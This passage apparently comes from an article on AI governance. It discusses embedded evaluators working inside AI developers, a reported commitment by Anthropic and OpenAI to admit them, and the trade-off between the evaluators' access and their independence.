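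Embedded evaluators would work inside the developer. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, committed the company to admitting them in his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would match the commitment. An evaluator present throughout testing can see abandoned runs and disappointing results that a contracted tester, who may have only a few weeks with a finished model, would never hear about. But the evaluator would depend on the company for daily access and might grow close to its staff. Evaluators' independence will depend largely on who pays them, whether the company can remove them, and whether they can publish criticism without its approval. It is unclear how far either company has carried out its promise.
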